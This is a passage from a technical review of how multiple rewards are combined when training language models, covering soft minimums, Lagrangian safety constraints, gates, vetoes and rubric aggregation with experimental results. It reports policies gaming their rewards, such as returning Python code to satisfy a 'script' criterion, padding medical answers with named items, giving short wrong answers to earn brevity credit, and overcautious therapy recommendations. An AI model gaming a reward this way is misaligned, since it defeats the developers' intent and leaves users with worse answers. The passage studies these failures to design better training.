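The soft minimum made little difference to final accuracy in a simpler task. Montero and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for calling the right tool correctly and another for following the required format. They averaged scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard over five runs per method. The 1.5B model scored 71.9% with both GDPO and the soft minimum, and 70.4% with a sum of raw rewards. The 3B model scored 80.7% with GDPO, 80.4% with the soft minimum, 80.3% with the sum and 81.4% with the variance penalty. Results varied by about 0.4 points between runs. The soft minimum's clearest benefit was that the 1.5B model learned the format faster.

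Following the lowest score is risky because a score may be low only through the judge's error. To test this, the researchers chose the criterion that the 3B model usually met least often and corrupted the judge's verdicts on it. In the harshest version, they flipped each verdict with a probability of 50%, which made the verdicts random. The minimum then gave this criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, up from 0.92 times before the corruption. The soft minimum also failed to detect that the criterion was unreliable, but it increased the weight much less, from 1.01 to 1.19 times an equal share.

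The figure of 0.92 is odd because the minimum is supposed to concentrate on the weakest criterion. Standardisation probably explains it. When only one of 16 responses meets a criterion, the other 15 each score about a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean, but when 15 meet it, the one that fails scores almost four standard deviations below. The minimum therefore penalises responses most for failing where the others succeed, and only slightly for failing a criterion that nearly all of them fail. A random verdict fails about half the responses, each by about one standard deviation, so the minimum gives it more weight than it gave the original criterion, which was rarely met.

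The corruption had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores, which changed by less than 0.01 in either direction. But the errors were random and affected only one criterion in a rubric of at least five. Montero and colleagues did not test a judge whose mistakes depend on some feature of the response, which a policy could learn to exploit.

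## Setting limits and gates instead of trading properties off

The soft minimum gives the lowest score the most influence, but it still rewards raising every property as far as possible. Some properties look more like requirements. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem isn't useful just because it is short, and thoroughness doesn't make up for giving away a private address. A developer who sees a property this way wants the other scores to count only once the policy meets the requirement.

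Even with a large weight on harmlessness, a high enough helpfulness score can still make up for harm, so developers have used constraints and gates instead. A constraint limits the average harm across all the policy's responses. A gate checks each response and withholds some or all of the reward from any that fails. Constraints therefore correspond to SER, which scores the average outcome, and gates to ESR, which scores individual outcomes.

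### A limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues proposed a constrained form of RLHF in *Safe RLHF* (2023). In place of a harmlessness reward, they use a cost model, whose score c(x, y) is higher for more harmful responses. If r(x, y) is the helpfulness reward, the goal is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the developer chooses. The KL penalty applies as before.

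A limit is useful only if the cost has a meaningful zero, which pairwise comparisons cannot supply. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a cost model that gets its zero from safety labels. The training data records which of two responses is more harmful and also labels each response as safe or unsafe. The loss therefore adds to the usual pairwise term a term −log σ(s · c) for each response, where c is the response's cost and s is 1 if the response is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. This term is small when unsafe responses have large positive costs and safe ones have large negative costs. Zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe, and c is roughly the log-odds that a response is unsafe.

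The standard way to build the limit into a single training objective is the Lagrangian, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes as

L = E[r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d)].

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the adjustment as

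ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J,

where α is a step size. Let J be the average cost minus the limit, and start with λ = 1 and α = 1, which makes the changes easy to see. Suppose the policy exceeds the limit by 0.4, then by 0.1 after some training, and then falls 0.2 below it.

| Step | Average cost minus limit | λ before | λ after | Weight on harmlessness after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 60% |
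| 2 | +0.1 | 1.49 | 1.73 | 63% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 55% |

The price of harm rises for as long as the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy meets it.

The last column gives the multiplier's share of the total weight. With λ fixed, the limit d contributes only a constant, so the policy trains on r − λc. If we count harmlessness as −c, this is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and λ on harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the training loss by 1 + λ, so the weights become 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. *Safe RLHF* puts half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost. Training multiplies the halves by these weights, so the penalty has the same strength whatever λ is. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes λ as an "adaptively optimized coefficient" that controls the weighting of cost.

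The geometry of the weighted sum leads to the same conclusion. The achievable averages form a convex set, so the best policy under a limit on average harm is also a best policy under some fixed weights. But with a limit, the developer specifies a tolerable level of harm instead of an exchange rate between harm and help. Once the policy is comfortably safe, a fixed weight keeps rewarding more cautious replies, which is how the early Anthropic policies came to recommend therapy so often. With a limit, λ shrinks and extra caution adds almost no reward.

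A small λ can be slow to grow back, though, because λ also appears on the right-hand side of the update. With α = 1, exceeding the limit by 0.4 raises λ by 49% if λ is 1, but by only 0.4% if λ is 0.01. A policy that turns harmful after a long safe period could therefore stay harmful for some time.

The early evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. *BeaverTails* reports that constrained training of Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, generally lowered the scores that a cost model gave its responses to red-team prompts. This is clearer evidence that training lowered the scores than that people would have found the responses safer.

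### What an average permits

In the email example, suppose the limit requires an average harmlessness score of at least zero. The reply that supplies the private address scores −1, and the reply that suggests the public office scores 1. A policy that gives each of them half the time has an average harmlessness of 0 and an average helpfulness of 2. Without a KL penalty, no other mix of the four replies meets the limit and is more helpful, so the best policy under this limit gives out a stranger's address half the time. The corresponding multiplier is 1, which makes the objective the plain sum, where these two replies tied.

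If this were the only prompt, lowering the limit to −1 would make the public-office reply the best choice every time. But the limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, so low costs on ordinary requests can offset a high cost on another. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though the tenth response is almost certainly unsafe.

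*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change the constraint itself. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that must hold with high confidence. RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs, which is most relevant to the example above because two policies with the same average cost can differ greatly in how often they produce a severe harm. The paper's own method, LARA, still trades reward off against cost, but it does so while the model generates text. This leaves the trained model unchanged, so a developer can revise the trade-off without retraining.

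### Llama 2's switch

A gate avoids the problem with averages because it is applied to each response separately. Meta used a kind of gate for its 2023 chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals would have been in tension in a single model. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the safety score for prompts tagged as safety-related and for any response whose safety score fell below a threshold. For all other responses, the reward was the helpfulness score.

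This rule never adds the two scores. A response that passes the safety threshold on an ordinary prompt can earn more only by being more helpful, and a response that fails can earn more only by being safer. The policy therefore has a direction for improvement on both sides of the threshold.

In the email example, the switch ranks the replies differently depending on whether someone has tagged the prompt. With a safety threshold of zero and no tag, the reply that suggests the public office gets its helpfulness score of 1, the reply that supplies the address gets its safety score of −1, and the flat refusal gets its helpfulness score of −2. Training would then favour giving away the address over refusing, because it treats −1 from the safety model as better than −2 from the helpfulness model, which may not be true. If the prompt has a safety tag, the refusal gets its safety score of 3 and beats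 the public-office reply, which gets 1.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Gates have become common in training on tasks with checkable answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested one on mathematics problems in *GDPO*, which introduced the method of that name. They gave one point for a correct answer and one for an answer no longer than 4,000 tokens. The length limit is much easier to learn than correctness. In a run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first.

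One remedy is to lower the weight on length. Another is to give the length reward only if the answer is also correct. The table lists the reward under each rule.

| Answer | Equal weights | Length weight of 0.25 | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and within the limit | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but within the limit | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

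With equal weights, a short wrong answer ties with a long correct one. Any length weight below 1 puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, as the gate does. Unlike the gate, the weighted sum still favours shorter wrong answers over longer ones. This matters most on problems that the policy gets wrong at every attempt, because the rewards then differ only because of length. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which cancels the weight, so it pushes the policy towards shorter answers on these problems as strongly with a length weight of 0.25 as with a weight of 1.

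Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and the correctness weight fixed at 1. Both GRPO and GDPO rescale the combined result, so a length weight of 0.25 has the same effect as raising the correctness weight to 4. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points on AIME, a competition for strong school students. The policy clearly began to write longer answers only at 0.25.

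The next table shows what the gate did at equal weights. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
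| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

The benefit of this gate depended on the training algorithm. With GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them, the gate raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average. The largest gain was 4.6 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. With GRPO, average accuracy did not change, although the answers became longer.

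Part of the gate's effect comes from relaxing the length limit far more than the smaller weights did, which gives the policy more room to solve hard problems. Liu and colleagues say that gated models did better on the prioritised property than models trained with a larger weight on it, but they tried no ratio above four to one. They also found that weights worked more predictably once the gate was in place. Lowering the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

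### Essential criteria in rubrics

Rubrics make the distinction between requirements and extras explicit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models to answer questions about images and mark each criterion as essential or additional. They compute a weighted sum over all the criteria and then set the reward to zero in any of three cases:

- the response fails an essential criterion, scoring below 0.5
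- it only partly meets two or more essential criteria, scoring at least 0.5 but less than 1
- it breaks a basic rule of form, for example by repeating itself in a loop or mixing languages.

They use the gate because strong performance on additional criteria could otherwise offset a failure on an essential one. The gate is slightly lenient, since a single partial miss doesn't close it.

Before applying the gate, the method rescales each criterion's scores within the group of responses to the same prompt. This spreads out the scores from some automatic checks that rate nearly everything highly. For example, a transcription with one mistake and another with ten might both score above 0.9. The rescaled scores run from 0.5 to 1 if every response is above a threshold, and from 0 to 0.5 if every response is below it, so no response can get full credit in a group where every response fails.

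Because of the rescaling, whether a response passes the gate depends partly on the other responses in its group. Suppose the group's raw scores run from 0.92 to 0.99 on each of two essential criteria. A response that scores 0.95 on both is rescaled to about 0.71 on both, which counts as two partial misses, so its reward falls to zero. The same response would have passed if the others in its group had been slightly worse.

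Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three collections of problems and tested it on 15 benchmarks. The model averaged 73.5 before this training. Training that checked only the final answer raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the three collections, and their method raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The gate's share of the improvement is unknown, because the method also adds rubrics, a specially trained judge and automatic checks of individual criteria, and Yu and colleagues report no run without the gate.

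### A veto against an average

*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) uses vetoes to stop a policy from exploiting gaps in a rubric. In one example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the output be a script, and the policy returned Python code.

To catch such cases, a judge model compares the highest-scoring response in each group with an anchor, which is a good response that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the policy's response has exploited a criterion, the judge either rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint that forbids the trick. Here it added a requirement that the script be for a broadcast and not a program. The reward is then

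r_veto = (share of criteria met) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ,

where each sᵢ is 1 if the response obeys one of these added constraints and 0 if it doesn't. OpenAI's safe-completions also multiply, but there a partly safe response keeps part of its reward. In *CARE*, one violation removes all of it. If the constraint were simply one more item in a rubric of ten, a violation would cost only a tenth of the maximum reward.

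Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base twice, once with the added constraints acting as vetoes and once with them averaged into the score. The table gives results on three instruction-following tests. The FollowBench figure is the share of prompts on which the response satisfied every constraint.

| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, averaged | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
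| Added constraints, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Added constraints as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes, but the judge sees no anchor | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The veto beat the average on all three tests, by one to two points. When Li and colleagues averaged the constraints in, the model did no better on InfoBench than with the original rubric, which fits their explanation that the policy made up for violations by scoring well elsewhere. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the combining rule, because the judge writes constraints in response to each policy's behavior, so the two runs also ended up with different rubrics. Li and colleagues trained their full method with three random seeds but did not repeat this ablation.

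The last row shows the danger of a veto. Without an anchor to compare against, the judge made more mistakes about what counted as cheating. In an audit, two stronger models both agreed with 95.2% of its decisions when it had the anchor and 65.3% when it didn't. Human reviewers of 200 cases agreed with 99.1% and 67.1%, respectively. Vetoes based on the less reliable judgements left the model worse on InfoBench and FollowBench than the fixed rubric with no vetoes did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a veto amplifies a wrongly specified constraint, and offer the audit as their answer.

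### A penalty confined to one dimension

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives strict criteria less influence on the total score. It trains agents, models that use software tools, and scores each run on four dimensions: tool choice, tool inputs, and the safety and helpfulness of the final reply. Breaking a strict criterion brings a penalty only on that criterion's dimension. The total is a weighted average of the four scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, with different weights for harmful, sensitive and benign requests.

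A high score on one dimension can therefore still make up for a low score on another. Suppose an agent breaks a strict rule about tools and gets −1 on that dimension, but scores 1 on the other three. With the published weights, its total is 0 on a harmful request, 0.41 on a sensitive one and 0.78 on a benign one. A veto would have given it the minimum score in all three cases.

On Qwen3-8B, this training reduced the average risk over four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while the score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. Loye and colleagues ablated the dimensions and their weights, but not the strict criteria. Removing the score for the safety of the final reply hurt results most, lowering the safety score by 12 points. Letting a model choose the weights for each task made little difference compared with fixed weights.

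One of their baselines is a pure gate, which gives a reward of 1 only if the agent passes every one of a few yes-or-no tests. On a sensitive request, for instance, the agent must finish, use at least one tool and use only safe ones. On Qwen3-8B, this rule reduced the average risk to 24.2%, a smaller reduction than the graded rubric achieved. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the gate broke down and the model scored 0% on ordinary tool use, whereas the graded rubric slightly improved that score. Critics of gates would expect this kind of failure, but it does not prove that gating was the cause, because the two rewards also check different things.

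### When every response fails

If every response in a group fails the gate and gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is most likely on the prompts where the policy most needs guidance, because its responses to them rarely pass. If each response passes with probability p, all G responses in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For a group of 8, the size that Yu and colleagues use, this is 43% when p is 10% and 92% when p is 1%.

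The methods address this difficulty mainly by limiting what the gate withholds. Liu and colleagues gate only the length reward. When they apply their method to programming, a program that passes nine of ten tests loses its length reward but keeps 0.9 for the tests it passed. Loye and colleagues leave three dimensions untouched when a strict criterion fails. In *CARE*, a veto arises only after the best response in a group has used a trick, and other responses that avoid the trick can still earn a reward. Yu and colleagues withhold everything, so their method depends on the policy passing often enough. Their base model's average rubric score on the training problems was between 0.31 and 0.42, so complete failure was at least not the norm. A Lagrangian constraint avoids the difficulty entirely, because r − λc distinguishes between any two responses with different costs, however harmful both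 are.

### Choosing the threshold

Every limit or gate needs a threshold. For a mathematics answer, the task supplies it because the answer is either right or wrong. For harm or style, someone has to choose it, and the papers on rubrics do not compare their thresholds with alternatives. The size of the penalty also needs care. In *RUBAS*, a run that never finishes gets −0.5, while a finished run can score as low as −1, so an agent heading for a very unsafe result would earn more by not finishing.

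Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find thresholds by experiment, though their purpose was to stop training before the policy starts exploiting errors in the reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the procedure and adapts it from several rule-based rewards to a learned reward model. The developer first trains policies on the reward with no KL penalty and plots their scores against those of a more trusted "gold" model, to find the point beyond which a higher reward no longer brings a higher gold score. The final training run then keeps the policy as close as possible to the base policy, subject to the reward reaching that point, which a Lagrange multiplier enforces.

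This method measures the threshold instead of guessing it, but it needs extra training runs and an evaluator that the developer trusts more than the reward model. An experiment can show where a reward stops tracking quality, but not how much harm is tolerable. With several properties, the right stopping point for one may also depend on the levels of the others.

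## May strength on one property make up for weakness on another?

A weighted sum lets strength on one property make up for weakness on another without limit. The other rules restrict this, but they have drawbacks. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on two questions. The first is whether the trade is acceptable, which is a question of values. A developer can't determine by experiment whether extra helpfulness could ever justify giving out a stranger's address. The second, which is empirical, is whether training with a rule that allows the trade produces a worse model.

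To test whether one training objective gives worse results than another, we need a standard for "worse", which means first deciding, at least in part, whether strength on one property may make up for weakness on another. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Multi-Reward Hacking* with a small model of training. In the simplest case, a policy can either guess, which always earns a point for brevity, or work carefully, which earns a point for correctness with probability ρ. No response earns both points. Training on the sum favours guessing, because it earns 1 point while careful work earns only ρ on average.

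Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the developer values a correct answer at 0.9 and a short one at 0.1. Careful work is then worth 0.27 on average and guessing 0.1, so training on the sum, which led the model to guess, has produced the wrong policy. If the developer's values are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, careful work is worth 0.18 and guessing 0.4, so guessing is the right policy.

### When the trade is acceptable

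*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to trading safety and legality against helpfulness at all. The objection would hold even if models trained on summed rewards did well on every benchmark. But few developers could refuse every such trade, because almost any useful answer about medicines or chemicals carries some small risk. The objection is strongest for severe violations, where developers tend to use gates.

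For other properties, a developer may want strength on one to make up for weakness on another. Fan and colleagues assume this when they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria a response meets. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, justify it by treating the criteria in a rubric as signs of a single underlying quality, much as exam questions are signs of how well a student knows a subject. A good response can miss a criterion, just as a good student can miss a question.

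One method uses a two-parameter item response model from educational testing. In its standard form, a response of quality θ meets criterion i with probability σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)), where bᵢ is the criterion's difficulty and aᵢ measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. If the a and b values are known, the verdicts affect the most likely θ only through the sum of aᵢ over the criteria the response met. The method therefore still relies on a weighted sum, with weights that come from data. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, it scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO across four sets of rubrics.

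The exam analogy fails when a criterion is a requirement in its own right. If a patient describes the symptoms of a heart attack, a good answer must include advice to call an ambulance, however well it does on the other twenty-nine criteria.

### A rubric as a sum

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge model scores each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list with its weights and returns a single score, which avoids tuning the weights by hand.

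*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, is the most thorough test of whether explicit aggregation trains worse models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, most of them with 20 to 30 criteria, then scored the policy on two separate sets of HealthBench criteria. *Rubric coverage* is its score on criteria written for each question, the same kind used in training. *Appropriateness* is its score on criteria that practising physicians agreed on and that the training never used. These criteria concern whether the response gets the main decision right for this user, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly.

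Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. On Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The trained 4B policy answered the test prompt "My baby has a fever." with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which rules out a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

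The paper attributes this to each criterion adding a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet. Correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, but with equal weights it adds the same reward as a reminder to drink water, which takes no such reasoning.

### Editing answers before training

If this explanation is right, the fault should be visible in the reward before any training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, edited them to mimic a trained policy, and scored them again. The table shows the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. "Grouped" uses the original criteria word for word but gives credit only when every criterion in a group holds. ProRubric is the paper's own method.

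| Edit | Sum | Grouped | ProRubric | Whole list scored at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

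Under the sum, an answer gains points overall if it drops its most important recommendation and mentions an extra medical term. In this test, grouping removes the reward for mentioning the term, as the paper predicts. But it doesn't increase the penalty for deleting the key advice, and even ProRubric deducts only 2.2 points. A likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group, so they had no credit to lose.

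### Changing the rule and changing everything else

The researchers then trained policies under different rules and conditions. All the trained rows below are averages over three runs on Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
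| Sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, whole list scored at once | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the sum had lost, about a third. This is the paper's clearest evidence against letting strengths offset weaknesses, because the criteria, the optimiser and the training prompts stayed the same. Coverage also rose slightly, so the gain did not come from neglecting the rubric.

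Changing the weights did not help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria zero weight, and gave needless tests a negative weight. A defender of the weighted sum would have expected this to work. But this was only one alternative set of weights, and critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the total.

The policy trained on the sum wrote four times as much as the untrained model, so length could be making its answers less appropriate. Halving the response limit shortened the answers by 42% but barely changed their appropriateness. Shortening alone therefore wasn't enough, but length may still do harm, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

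The choice of judge affects the size of the loss but not its direction. The drop was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores above, and 8.2 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores overall but ranked the models in nearly the same order. On HealthBench's test of agreement with physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but it was weakest on complex responses. No physician graded the trained policies' answers.

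The main runs had no KL penalty. The next table shows what happened when the researchers added one.

| KL coefficient | Sum: coverage | Sum: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.1 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 |

A strong penalty restores most of the appropriateness under the sum, which the researchers attribute to the policy having almost stopped learning. ProRubric kept its lead at every setting. Before the experiment, the researchers set a required lead of at least 10 points at a penalty of 0.005 and 5 points at 0.04. The actual leads were 11.1 and 4.3 points, so ProRubric met the first requirement but missed the second.

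To check the data, they fine-tuned the same model to imitate a set of published responses, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, higher than under any reinforcement learning rule, and the model's HealthBench score was level with ProRubric's. Imitation did more harm on other benchmarks, including a 12-point drop for the 8B model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The result suggests that rubric scores are fairly safe for picking good responses, and that problems start when a model is optimised against them for hundreds of steps. Under the sum, most of the damage came early. In a repeat of the main runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300.

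### Groups with failure clauses

Before training, ProRubric uses a language model to sort each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. The model rewrites each group as a short description and also adds a failure clause, a condition that voids the group however good the rest of the answer is. A group's weight is the total weight of its criteria. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group.

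In one example, a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), the possible causes (118), the expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

The reward is still a weighted sum of the four verdicts. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but passes the other three groups gets 174 of 233 points, or 75%. ProRubric therefore prevents compensation within a stage of the consultation but permits it between stages. If nothing should make up for a missed emergency, that group would need a gate, like the ones other rubric methods put on essential criteria.

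The failure clauses contributed little. Removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5 and barely changed coverage. ProRubric also allows compensation in another way, because a model can still complete a group by adding relevant material that nobody requested. The trained model's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's and scored 17 points lower on appropriateness.

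### Evidence on the other side

Scoring the whole list at once did as well as ProRubric, recovering 38% of the loss. This weakens the case for conjunction, because a judge that returns one overall score can let strengths offset weaknesses. Giving each ProRubric group a grade from 0 to 3 instead of a pass or fail also worked about as well (36.3). A single group containing every criterion matched ProRubric on appropriateness but not on coverage. In about two-thirds of its groups of sampled responses, every response received the same reward, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore do not claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. Their evidence counts against scoring small criteria separately and adding up the results, but it doesn't establish how much a judge reading the whole answer should let strengths make up for weaknesses.

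The sum scored higher than ProRubric on some tests. On GPQA-Diamond, it led by 44.7 to 43.9 with the 4B model, but this lead means little because the test has only 198 questions and the gap varied widely between the three runs (ProRubric's margin over the sum was −3.5, −5.6 and +6.6). The sum also led on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly question answering, at both model sizes (62.9 against 61.1, and 65.8 against 64.9). That test rewards breadth, so the tendency of models trained on the sum to add more material helps.

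The researchers also asked two judge models to compare answers without a rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which the untrained model beat the policy trained on the sum.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed almost completely in science. The trained policy's science answers were more complete and more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the completeness as worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. In effect, the judges differed on whether strength on one property may make up for weakness on another, and measuring the answers more accurately would not make them agree. They also disagreed about ProRubric in medicine, where the untrained model won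 33% of decided comparisons according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 80% according to GPT-5.6-luna.

### Which rubrics lead to a collapse

To compare domains, the researchers scored answers to 200 prompts in each on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's circumstances, leaves out unhelpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. They also repeated two of the edits on the untrained model's answers in every domain.

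| Domain | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric | Reward under the sum for naming an item | Reward under the sum for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Appropriateness fell furthest in medicine, where simply naming things earned the most reward. Science criteria often require a derivation, so naming things earned nothing there, but longer explanations still raised the reward. In writing, appropriateness rose even though the rubric rewarded added material almost as much as the medical rubric did. The paper does not explain this exception.

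The benefit of changing only the rule also varied by domain. In dialogue, grouping the original criteria restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level in the one run tested. In science, grouping and scoring the whole list at once each recovered at most about 3 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5 on average. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question and the others about 30, so four domains are too few to tell whether the subject or the rubric's design explains the difference.

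### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

The policy may have gone wrong because the rubric left something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had already reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with a weighted sum. Even with a strong judge during training, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The answers improved mostly in completeness and became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers blame rubrics that omit important ways an answer can fail. All their runs used a sum, so they could not test whether the sum was also at fault.

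*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a partial test of the two explanations as a side experiment. The researchers added a criterion to every medical rubric that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They gave this criterion as much weight as an average ProRubric group.

| Appropriateness | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
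| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to the sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. Doing both raised it by 17.1 points. Missing criteria and the use of addition therefore both seem to lower appropriateness, and fixing one does not remove the need to fix the other. The new criterion is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria measure, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of a more complete rubric. Still, a developer who already knows what is missing may find it easier to add that criterion than to change the combination rule.

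Mahmoud and colleagues also studied 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion that all three stronger judges rejected. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. This kind of error directly affects a rule that requires a whole group of criteria to hold, because the rule depends on the judge recognizing when a requirement is only partly met. In the edit test, partly meeting a criterion earned slightly more under ProRubric (+3.3) than under the sum (+2.2), which may reflect the same weakness.

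### Other experiments that change the rule

The clearest results come from tasks where strength on one property clearly should not make up for weakness on another. *ToolRLA* (2026) trains agents to use software tools and compares a product of rewards with a sum, using GRPO for both. With the sum, the tool error rate rose from 15% to 22% and task completion fell by 8 percentage points. The policy had learned to make up for choosing the wrong tool by filling in that tool's inputs well.

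Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for correctness and another for brevity. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone found it in 205 tokens, while a model trained on the sum of the two rewards gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens. Qwen3-4B trained on the sum solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts. A gate that counted brevity only for correct answers raised this to 58%, with responses 44% shorter than under training on correctness alone. Reducing the weight on brevity in the sum delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

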